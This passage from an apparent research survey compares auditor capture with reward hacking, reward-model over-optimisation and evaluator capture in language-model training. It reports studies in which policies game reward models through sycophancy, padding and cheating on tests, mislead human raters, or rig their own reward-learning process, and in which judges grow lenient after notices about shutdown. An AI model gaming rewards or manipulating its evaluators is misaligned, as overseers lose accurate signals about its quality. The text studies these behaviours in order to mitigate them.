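A developer can also leave the reward model alone and correct its scores as new exploits appear. In the method that Baldo and colleagues call Dynalize, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs every five training steps, together with their scores. It looks for faults in the high-scoring ones and can add one new penalty to a list. Another language model checks every output against the list, and the reward becomes:

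reward = r(y) − 0.5 × (number of listed faults in y)

Suppose one reply scores 1.4 and another 0.7, but the first has two listed faults. The penalties lower its reward to 0.4, so training now favours the second. A penalty is removed from the list when no output in a training step has the fault.

| Task and benchmark | Reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
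| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, EQ-Bench (0–100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, EQ-Bench (0–100) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the final score with penalties was higher than the best score without them, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have done as well. The language model that wrote the penalties also scored the results, which could have favoured the method, but the gains in counselling were equal or larger when two other models scored the results.

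The penalties did not stop the decline altogether. The method can respond to a fault only after the policy has begun to show it, and only if a language model can describe the fault in words and recognise it in a single output. Like retraining, though, the penalties supply a new judgement of the policy's current outputs.

Beigi and colleagues also kept the reward model frozen, but they corrected its scores with a classifier that reads its internal calculations. They trained the classifier and a policy that searched for exploits against each other. The classifier estimates the probability that an output is genuinely good, and the developer multiplies the reward by that probability raised to a power, usually 2. The classifier gave good outputs an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. After the correction, good outputs kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%. The reward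 model had scored the two groups almost equally, so its internal calculations contained information about the exploits that was missing from its scores.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
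| Original reward model with classifier | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The classifier also preserved more of the policy's helpfulness than retraining did. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to retraining being a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the classifier checks every output. But they froze the classifier too before training the final policy. A frozen classifier multiplied by a frozen reward model is still a fixed evaluator, and a policy could overfit it given enough training. The comparison shows that their classifier beat one round of retraining, but not how it would compare with four rounds.

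### Refitting the reward model at every step

If occasional retraining leaves a policy time to overfit, a developer might refit the reward model continually. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that generates videos. Its reward model scores videos in the compressed form that the generator works with, so it takes little compute to use but is very easy to exploit. When the generator was trained against a fixed version of the reward model with no other restraint, its videos began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100.

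CORE refits the final layers of the reward model ten times for every update of the generator. The reward model learns to score a preferred real video above both a newly generated one and a real one that people liked less. Without the second comparison, it might learn only to tell real videos from generated ones. The method needs no new human judgements, because it treats every generated video as worse than the preferred real one.

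The researchers assessed the results on VBench, a set of automatic measures of video quality. The table gives the score for motion and the average of six measures.

| Reward model | Generator update | Motion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 68.1 | 81.4 |
| Fixed | 500 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| Refitted, generator not anchored | 300 | 89.7 | 83.6 |
| Refitted, generator not anchored | 750 | 19.4 | 73.4 |
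| CORE | 600 | 86.7 | 84.1 |

Continual refitting alone improved the videos briefly and then failed badly. The generator ended up making nearly still videos, which do well on measures of consistency from one frame to the next. CORE avoided this by changing the generator's training objective. The failed runs pushed the generator towards a fixed score of 0.9, which the reward model almost never gave. CORE stops pushing when a generated video scores as high as the matching real one, and it also pulls generated videos towards real ones in the reward model's internal features. The reward model kept changing in both cases, so the difference in outcome came from how hard training pushed the generator towards a high score.

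The evidence that CORE avoids the collapse is stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos. The appendix to *CORE* lists two runs with this objective at step 600, and their six scores average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the generator before training.

### Why the results conflict

In all of these studies, policies overfit fixed reward models, and none of the changes tested removed the problem completely. The results differ on whether changing the reward model brings steady progress. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round in Wolf and colleagues' study, but the retrained model in the counselling study failed again and the continually refitted one in the video study collapsed.

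Some of this conflict comes from what the researchers measured. A policy can overfit every retrained reward model but overfit each one less than the last, which is roughly what happened in the four-round simulation. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model once, so they could not have seen such a trend.

The source of the new judgements probably matters more. The four-round simulation had a judge that was right by definition. The counselling study relied partly on the old reward model to choose its new examples, and Su and colleagues assumed that generated videos were worse but had nobody compare them. Retraining worked best where the new judgements were most reliable, but the studies also differ in task and policy size, so this pattern is only suggestive.

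An experiment with four runs could test whether retraining the reward model helps without restarting the policy. Two runs would retrain the reward model on fresh human comparisons, and two on pairs chosen with the old model's scores. In each group, one policy would restart training and the other would continue. If fresh comparisons helped only the policy that restarted, developers would have little reason to expect much from changing the reward model partway through training.

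## When a learned evaluator can be captured

A frozen reward model that reads only the prompt and the output can't be captured, because it always gives the same text the same score. But many evaluators in AI development don't fit this description. Developers retrain reward models on the policy's outputs, fit them to human raters' choices, or use language models as judges and give them information besides the output. They also choose which evaluator to use. Each of these practices could allow capture, although some of the best-known evidence concerns something else.

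### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

Retraining the reward model can correct errors that a policy has overfitted to, but it also makes the reward model depend on the policy. Raters compare the policy's outputs, so a policy that wrote differently would face a different reward model in the next round.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied this dependence in an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. Let a history h be the full record of what the agent did and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process settles on reward function R after h. An agent that follows policy π should then expect to end up with this average reward function:

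E(π) = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R, summed over every h and R

The process is riggable if the agent can change this average by acting differently. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. A child who wants to be a banker gets 10 points for succeeding, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets 1.

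| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor with equal probability, each independently of the other | Decides the goal if they disagree, but "banker" has a 50% chance either way | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor, and the child knows this | Decides the goal | Riggable |

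In the riggable case, the child would ask the mother even if asking lost a point under either goal, because 9 points is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent whose parents would both say doctor, and it learned to ask neither. If it stayed undecided, it could expect half of the banker's 10 points, while an answer would have left it with the doctor's single point.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns one when the other side wins. The reward still has a 50% chance of being for a white win, so the average is the same, but now the agent only has to lose to earn it. Similarly, a retrained reward model could have the same average score as before while favouring quite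 different outputs. A developer should therefore compare the old and new models' scores output by output.

Ordinary training gives a policy less reason to interfere than these agents have. As Gauthier and colleagues pointed out, such training treats the current reward model as fixed, so it doesn't reward a policy for influencing the next one. But a policy can affect the next reward model even when training doesn't reward it for doing so.

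Suppose a policy happens to begin its careful answers, but not its careless ones, with a friendly greeting. Raters ignore the greeting and choose the careful answer 80% of the time. A reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39 points, fits these choices, but the comparisons don't determine how much of the gap comes from the care and how much from the greeting. The retrained reward model might assign 0.7 of those points to the greeting. An old answer with a greeting would then score 0.7 points higher than an otherwise identical answer without one, although no rater wanted greetings.

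This meets the definition of capture. The reward model now scores the same work differently, the change favours the policy, and the policy's influence on the data caused it. Capture doesn't require intent. Retraining the reward model to mark down padding would also change its scores, but against the policy and towards what raters want.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. The greeting is one way this could happen. But the four-round simulation by Wolf and colleagues shows that retraining can also reduce the problem.

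Armstrong and colleagues suggest a remedy based on what would have happened without the agent. If we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If we instead tell it to maximise what the person would have written had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

The nearest equivalent for a reward model is to collect comparisons only from a policy that training doesn't affect, such as the initial one. But those comparisons would contain little about the current policy's exploits, which are the reason for retraining. A developer could instead keep using the current policy's outputs and add or remove greetings at random before the raters see them, so that the reward model could learn that greetings don't matter. This helps only with features that the developer thinks to vary. Armstrong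 and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable".

### Human raters who approve wrong answers

Reward models learn from human choices, so a policy that captured the raters could affect every reward model fitted to their judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects raters' accuracy.

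One 7-billion-parameter model was trained to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another was trained to write programs. The reward for the reading task came from either a reward model fitted to judgements of similar answers or one fitted to general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed two easy tests. Thirty-five raters then had three minutes to check each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

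| Training | All judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The approval figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all questions, the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed.

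In Wen and colleagues' study, the same raters made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs because those outputs were harder to judge, which is overfitting rather than capture. The paper describes this as training weakening people's ability to evaluate, but the raters had not become more lenient. They didn't know which model had written an output, saw each question only once, and earned more for correct judgements. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, 558 seconds compared with 540.

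The raters had never supplied the reward during this training. The programming model had learned to pass easy tests, and the raters approved its wrong programs because they relied on a few simple tests of their own. A new group of raters with the same habit would probably have approved the same programs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the training code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the story, so the models could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check whether the answer was right. The policy received only the opening of each story, which Chandna et al. estimate was too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. The policy could still learn to sound correct on those questions without having the information to answer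 them.

Wen explained that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other sources of information that the reward models lacked. They reran the reading task with the general reward model and made three changes: they gave the reward model and the policy the full story, used the newer Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy rose little above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

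They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues' raters still approved more wrong answers, but the criticism casts doubt on whether a competent developer's training would produce such answers, so the large increases in the table are a poor guide to current practice.

Human raters can be captured in other circumstances. Chandna and colleagues distinguish hired annotators from users, and note that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. A user may return to the same assistant every day for months. If she then rates its answer 8 but would have rated the same answer 7 from an unfamiliar assistant, she may have been captured by the relationship. Swapping the assistants' names at random would test for this.

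A reward model could pick up such leniency without being captured itself. If the assistant has a recognisable style, a reward model fitted to its users' ratings may learn to score that style higher. If its parameters were then fixed, it would keep doing so after those users had left. Scoring old outputs again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the favouritism was already in the ratings, so the developer would have to test the raters.

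### Judges that share an origin with the policy

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, and the judge may be related to the model it scores. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured whether this affects the scores. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

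The preference leakage score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than the two judges do on average. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. If Gemini favours its own student by the same amount, the score for the pair is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues then varied how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

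| Relation between the judge and the source of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges did little or no better than chance when asked to recognise their own students' answers, which is evidence against familiarity as an explanation. Still, the answers did carry traces of their origin, since a small classifier could identify which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues used another model to rewrite the answers in a different style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

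The results fit a shared stylistic preference better than loyalty to the student. A judge that favours a certain tone also writes in that tone, and its student learns to do the same. The judge would presumably score an unrelated model just as highly for writing that way. It had this preference before the student existed, so this isn't capture, even though the two models are related.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports a similar difference in education. A language model rated feedback written by a language model higher than human raters did, and rated teaching assistants' feedback lower. This too could come from a preference for that kind of writing. A name-swap test could show whether the judge favours feedback because it comes from a related model.

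A judge can also inherit preferences from the policy. If a developer trains the next judge on the current policy's answers, those answers can shift the judge's scores in the policy's favour. That would be capture through the policy's influence, as in the greeting example, and comparing the old and new judges' scores on the same set of old answers would reveal it.

Replacing the judge helps against shared taste if the new judge has a different origin. Switching from one Gemini model to another would probably leave some of the preference in place. GPT-4o and Llama, which come from different developers, had near-zero measured bias towards their own students relative to each other, though they may still share tastes that differ from people's.

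### Judges told about the consequences

A judge with fixed parameters can give the same answer a different score if its instructions change. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested this by having three language models label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw every answer four times, once with a plain instruction and once with each of three added notices: that low scores would lead to retraining, that they would lead to permanent shutdown, and that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

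Gupta and colleagues report that the notices lowered the share of answers judged unsafe by roughly three percentage points on average. Their detailed results imply a smaller effect. The unweighted average is 2.7 points for answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 0.5 points for WildGuard, a similar collection. Of the 72 comparisons across both collections, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 did not change.

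The largest drop in either collection was 9.8 percentage points, when a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judged ambiguous answers. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under the plain instruction and 23.3% after a notice about release to millions of users. That notice should have made a careful judge stricter. A keyword search of 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences in this judge's written reasoning, though such a search can miss unusual wording.

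The experiment lacks a control that would help explain these shifts. The plain instruction contained no notice, whereas the other three contained one labelled as important context. A notice of similar length about something irrelevant would have shown whether the judges responded to the consequences or became more lenient after any added text. The judges also became more lenient after the notice that promised wide release, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

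Even if the consequences caused the shift, it falls just short of capture. The judges had no relationship with the models they assessed and gained nothing from leniency, and the researchers wrote the notices. But the experiment shows that fixed parameters alone don't protect a judge that reads more than the output. If the policy could write to a log that the judge reads, and a plea in that log raised its scores, the policy would have captured the judge.

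A developer can prevent this by leaving the notice or the log out of the judge's instructions. Switching judges would be less reliable, since all three judges in the experiment became more lenient on average.

### Familiarity that grows over time

A shared origin and a notice about consequences are both different from an auditor's eight years of working with the same finance director. A language-model judge normally starts each judgement with no record of the last one, so it could become familiar with a policy only if the developer trained it further on its exchanges with that policy or let it read a record of them.

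Such a record could affect both the policy's answers and the judge's scores. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) studies a similar problem in groups of models that see one another's opinions. It separates the effect of those opinions on how a model revises its answer from their effect on how a judge rates the revised answer.

The same approach could test for familiarity. Suppose a judge scores 100 fixed answers, each labelled with the policy that wrote it, after reading different histories. These results are invented:

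| What the judge reads first | Average score |
|---|---|
| No earlier exchanges | 7.0 |
| 50 good exchanges with another policy | 7.1 |
| 50 equally good exchanges with this policy | 7.6 |

Reading good exchanges of any kind raises the score by 0.1, and the judge's history with this policy adds another 0.5. The answers are the same each time, so the 0.5 doesn't come from better work. If the judge is supposed to score each answer on its own merits, it would be captured by its relationship with the policy.

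Rotation would work unusually well here, because the developer could restore the original scores by deleting the record. The judge would lose any useful knowledge in the record, but the developer could reload the record to recover it. The developer could also run the judge with and without the record to see how much it affects the scores.

### The developer who chooses the evaluator

A company that must change its auditor can still look for a lenient successor. This practice, called opinion shopping, is hard to detect under a rotation rule because every company has an innocent reason to switch. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) looks for it in South Korean data from 2000 to 2009. For part of that period, companies had to keep an auditor for three years at a time. From 2006 they also couldn't keep the same audit firm for more than two consecutive terms.

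The study estimates how likely the present auditor and a successor would each be to give an unfavourable opinion, using data from companies that were free to choose. It then applies these estimates to companies that had no choice. A company with a 25% chance of an unfavourable opinion from its present auditor and a 10% chance from a successor would presumably prefer to switch. If the rotation rule requires it to switch, the study classes it as a disguised opinion shopper. The study does the same for a company that would prefer to stay and has to stay.

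The study found that disguised shoppers benefited under the rule that made companies keep their auditors. It found no benefit to them under the rotation rule, which might have been expected to help them. Under the retention rule, they received more favourable opinions, had larger unexplained accruals and more reporting irregularities, and were more likely to rehire the same auditor once they were free to choose.

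The more favourable opinions partly result from the method, which selects companies whose required auditor is predicted to be lenient. The accruals and irregularities are better evidence, because the method doesn't use them to select companies. The lack of a benefit under rotation is less certain, since the data cover only the first four years of that rule.

The study therefore suggests, if anything, that a forced change made a favourable result harder to secure, not that companies defeated rotation. It also cites 2024 research by Lee and colleagues, who found that opinion shopping in Korea increased under rotation and decreased under mandatory retention, compared with free choice. Both findings could be right, because companies that have to switch may search harder for a lenient auditor and still fail to benefit from the one they find.

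Capture begins when an auditor becomes lenient in order to win or keep the work. A company that chooses a lenient auditor has not necessarily captured it, because the auditor may judge everyone that way. The rehiring in Korea is consistent with companies rewarding leniency, though a company might also rehire an auditor because it was satisfied with the service.

The developer usually trains the policy and picks its evaluator. Suppose a developer fits five reward models and uses each to estimate the quality of the same finished policy. If the estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest will overstate the policy's quality by about 0.58 points on average. A developer who reports only that estimate has shopped for an opinion, even though none of the reward models has changed.

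Picking a favourable scorer could be easier with reward models than with auditors, because a developer can discard several reward models without telling anyone, while a listed company can't change its auditor in secret. Each scheduled replacement would give the developer another chance to do this. A developer who believes that the policy is good may also do it sincerely, taking a low score as a sign that the reward model is broken.

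The people who build a reward model can hope to be hired again, although the model itself has no such motive. A contractor that expects to lose a developer's next order if it supplies a strict reward model has much the same incentive as an auditor who depends on future fees. The contractor would be captured, and its reward model would therefore be lenient from the first day of training.

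## Audit lessons that carry over

Some audit practices would help even if the auditor and the client had never met, and developers can borrow those. The usual argument for rotating auditors doesn't apply to a frozen reward model, because the model has no relationship for rotation to end.

### A successor that makes different mistakes

When a company changes its audit firm, the new auditors bring another firm's manual, training and habits, which accounting researchers call the firm's style. *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe, 2014) found that two American companies in the same industry reported more similar earnings when the same Big Four firm audited both than when different Big Four firms did. Similarly, Federsel found that a new firm changed the issues in an audit report far more than a new partner did. If one firm's usual tests miss a false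 entry every year, another firm's tests may catch it, even if nobody at the first firm was friendly with the client. Neither study shows how often this happens, because earnings and lists of issues don't show what an auditor missed.

A new reward model can help for the same reason, but how much it helps depends on how different its errors are from the old one's. In the earlier example with 16 answers, the evaluator overrated the winner by 1.25 points. Suppose a successor's errors are normally distributed with the same spread and have a correlation of ρ with the old evaluator's errors. The successor will then overrate that winner by 1.25 × ρ points on average. If ρ is zero, it is right about the winner on average, but if ρ is 0.9, it still overrates the winner by about 1.13 points, even though it has never scored the policy before.

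Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested what makes reward models differ. They pretrained T5, an older language model, on general text five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons, again changing only the seed. This gave them 25 reward models of each size for each task.

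The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they agreed with people about summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choices.

| Who scores the chosen summaries | Average score of a random summary | Average score of the best of 64 | Gain |
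|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose them | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Reward models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Reward models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

A successor with the same pretraining would have measured 89% of the gain that the old reward model measured, and one with different pretraining would have measured 76%. None of these scores is the true quality, so even the gain that all the reward models measured may partly be a shared error.

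Fine-tuning the same pretrained model again is therefore a little like replacing the audit partner but keeping the firm, while starting from a separately pretrained model is more like changing firms. Even the five separately pretrained copies learned from the same web text, much as rival audit firms follow the same auditing standards.

### Using several reward models at once

A developer can also train a policy against several reward models together, which researchers call an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this in a simulation like the one Gao and colleagues used, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Their five reward models differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Besides taking the average or the lowest score, as Wolf and colleagues later did, they tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

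reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose the five reward models score one answer 8, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and all score another 3.5. The first answer has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But its scores have a variance of 4, so subtracting λ times the variance, with λ at 0.5, lowers its reward to 2 and the second answer wins. If all five models score a padded answer 8, however, every method gives it 8.

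In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 outputs, Coste and colleagues saw no fall in quality when they used the lowest score from several reward models or penalised disagreement between them. Quality fell when they used the average score after deliberately mislabelling a quarter of the comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty stopped it. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which also limited the policy's improvement.

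Eisenstein and colleagues found less encouraging results. They used real human comparisons and measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting policy. When a single reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, this happened 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for five with different pretraining. More varied ensembles did better, but the researchers also found five exploits that none of their ensembles prevented. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, while roughly 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

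The two studies may differ because human choices contain patterns that random labelling mistakes do not. The summaries people preferred were slightly longer than those they rejected, so every reward model fitted to those choices could learn to favour length. Eisenstein and colleagues add that all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. The models in an ensemble then agree with each other, so a penalty on disagreement has no effect.

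Adding more members does little about this. If each of k reward models has errors with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has this variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With five members, the standard deviation falls to 0.45 if they are uncorrelated, but only to 0.82 if their correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, adding more members cannot bring it below 0.77.

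Both studies are now dated, and their models were small. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises later work that reduced the computing resources ensembles need, either by having the members share most of their parameters or by averaging the parameters into one model. Sharing more parameters may well make an ensemble less varied, since its members have fewer ways to differ.

### How often newer language models share mistakes

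Developers now often use a general language model as the judge, so a replacement might come from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how different such models are. They collected models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked at the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
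|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but on HELM the company mattered less than accuracy. Coming from the same company was associated with 2.2 percentage points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that two models will make different mistakes.

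Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is 0.42. Goel and colleagues refine this by using the probability each model gives to every option.

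The benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found even more overlap. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

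Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts people as well as models. The overlap is still a problem for a developer who needs a new reward model to detect what the old one missed. The more serious limitation is that choosing an option in a test differs from scoring a long answer, so these percentages can't be applied to reward models.

Before replacing a reward model, a developer can measure how many of its errors each candidate shares. Suppose people identify 200 of the policy's outputs that the old reward model overrated. If one candidate overrates 150 of them and another overrates 40, the second is the better successor, even if both do equally well on ordinary comparisons.

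### Checks that a client can't predict

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards that more than 130 jurisdictions use. Its fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to include "an element of unpredictability" in their choice of procedures. According to the standard, people inside a company who are "familiar with the audit procedures normally performed" may be better placed to conceal fraud. A former auditor who joins the client would have this familiarity, and a finance director can gain it by watching audits for a few years.

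The standard suggests testing accounts too small to matter on their own, changing the timing of tests, visiting sites without notice and lowering the thresholds for further investigation. The auditor judges how much unpredictability to include. The idea predates the revision, since the board's fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, lists unpredictability among the responses that the revision strengthened.

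The finance director in the earlier example splits a false sale of $180,000 into four invoices of $45,000 because the team ignores invoices below $50,000. If the team also opens a random 10% of the smaller invoices, it has a 34% chance of opening at least one of the four. If she splits the sale into 40 invoices of $4,500, the chance rises to 98.5%, so she can no longer use her knowledge of the rule to get around it.

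### Random checks in training

Yang and colleagues applied a similar idea to training by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward. They graded all 16 answers to a prompt against the same remaining criteria to compare them fairly, and they changed the selection of criteria at every training step. The table shows the average score Claude gave the policies between steps 400 and 600, when those trained on the full rubric were past their peak.

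| Policy | Subject | Full rubric | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The best scores during training were about the same with and without the change, so its main effect was to slow the later decline. Leaving out about 60% of the criteria was too much. The 8B policy then scored 27.7 in medicine, slightly worse than with the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

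The smaller gains may be noise, since Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting once. When they repeated the 4B medical run with half the criteria left out, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which erases the gain over the full rubric. The 8B policy's improvement of about seven points in science is less likely to be noise.

### Why a policy can still learn a random selection

A finance director has to decide where to hide a false sale before she knows which invoices the auditors will open. Training, by contrast, optimizes a policy's average reward over thousands of scored attempts, and randomly leaving out criteria barely changes that average.

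Let each criterion k have weight w, and let δ be 1 if answer A meets it and B doesn't, −1 if only B meets it, and 0 otherwise. With the full rubric, A leads B by the sum of w × δ over all criteria. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, then:

average lead = (1 − f) × (lead with the full rubric)

Leaving out half the criteria halves one answer's lead over another, on average. The training algorithm then rescales the rewards for each prompt by their spread, which mostly undoes the halving. A padded answer that beats a concise one under the full rubric will still beat it on average.

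Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and an empty template with headings and a summary satisfies three of them. Leaving out five criteria at random removes all three only 8.3% of the time (21 of the 252 possible selections). In the other 91.7% of cases, the template still earns some credit.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the change helps through the noise it adds, though they present this as intuition. Suppose one answer leads by four points because it meets one criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads by four because it meets four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average two points. But the standard deviation is 2 for the first lead and 1 for the second, so a trick that satisfies one heavy criterion gives the policy a less steady signal.

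They also tried leaving out similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of an omitted criterion could not keep rewarding the same trick. In the template example, all three criteria would be left out together about half the time. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than leaving out criteria separately. But the largest gain came from the 4B medical runs, where in an earlier pair of runs leaving out similar criteria together scored lower, at 25.1 against 26.2.

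An audit team can surprise a client with a procedure it has never used on that client, but a random selection from a rubric contains only criteria that the policy has already been trained on. If the rubric has no criterion that penalises invented facts, no selection from it will penalise them. It would be closer to the audit rule to keep writing new criteria, or to have people examine some outputs without a rubric.

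Audits also deter fraud because a finance director who is caught once can lose her career, whereas a policy whose trick fails usually just misses some reward. Suppose a trick gains one point when nobody looks, and a careful check covers 10% of outputs. The penalty for being caught must exceed nine points for the trick to lower average reward, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. Rare checks can therefore discourage an exploit in training, but only if the penalty is large and the check reliably recognises the exploit.

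### A reviewer who had no part in the work

Before an audit firm signs its opinion on a listed company, someone who did not lead the audit (such as the concurring partner in the United States) reviews the work. By then, managers may have revised the accounts several times to answer the lead partner's objections, and the lead partner's approval is partly a result of those revisions. The reviewer has the advantage of judging accounts that nobody has revised to satisfy her. She loses this advantage if she advises on the entries as they are being written, because she would then be reviewing her own advice, which the IESBA Code treats as a self-review threat.

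The counterpart in training is a held-out evaluator, whose scores developers never use to train or select the policy. Researchers used evaluators like this to show that policies overfit rubric verifiers. If the training evaluator's scores rise while the held-out evaluator's fall, the policy may be overfitting to the training evaluator, which developers could not detect from that evaluator's scores alone.

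Keeping an evaluator out of training doesn't make its errors different. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a larger reward model that had been held out of training, but it still overestimated them. It had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models used in training. When they also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, they found more reward hacking.

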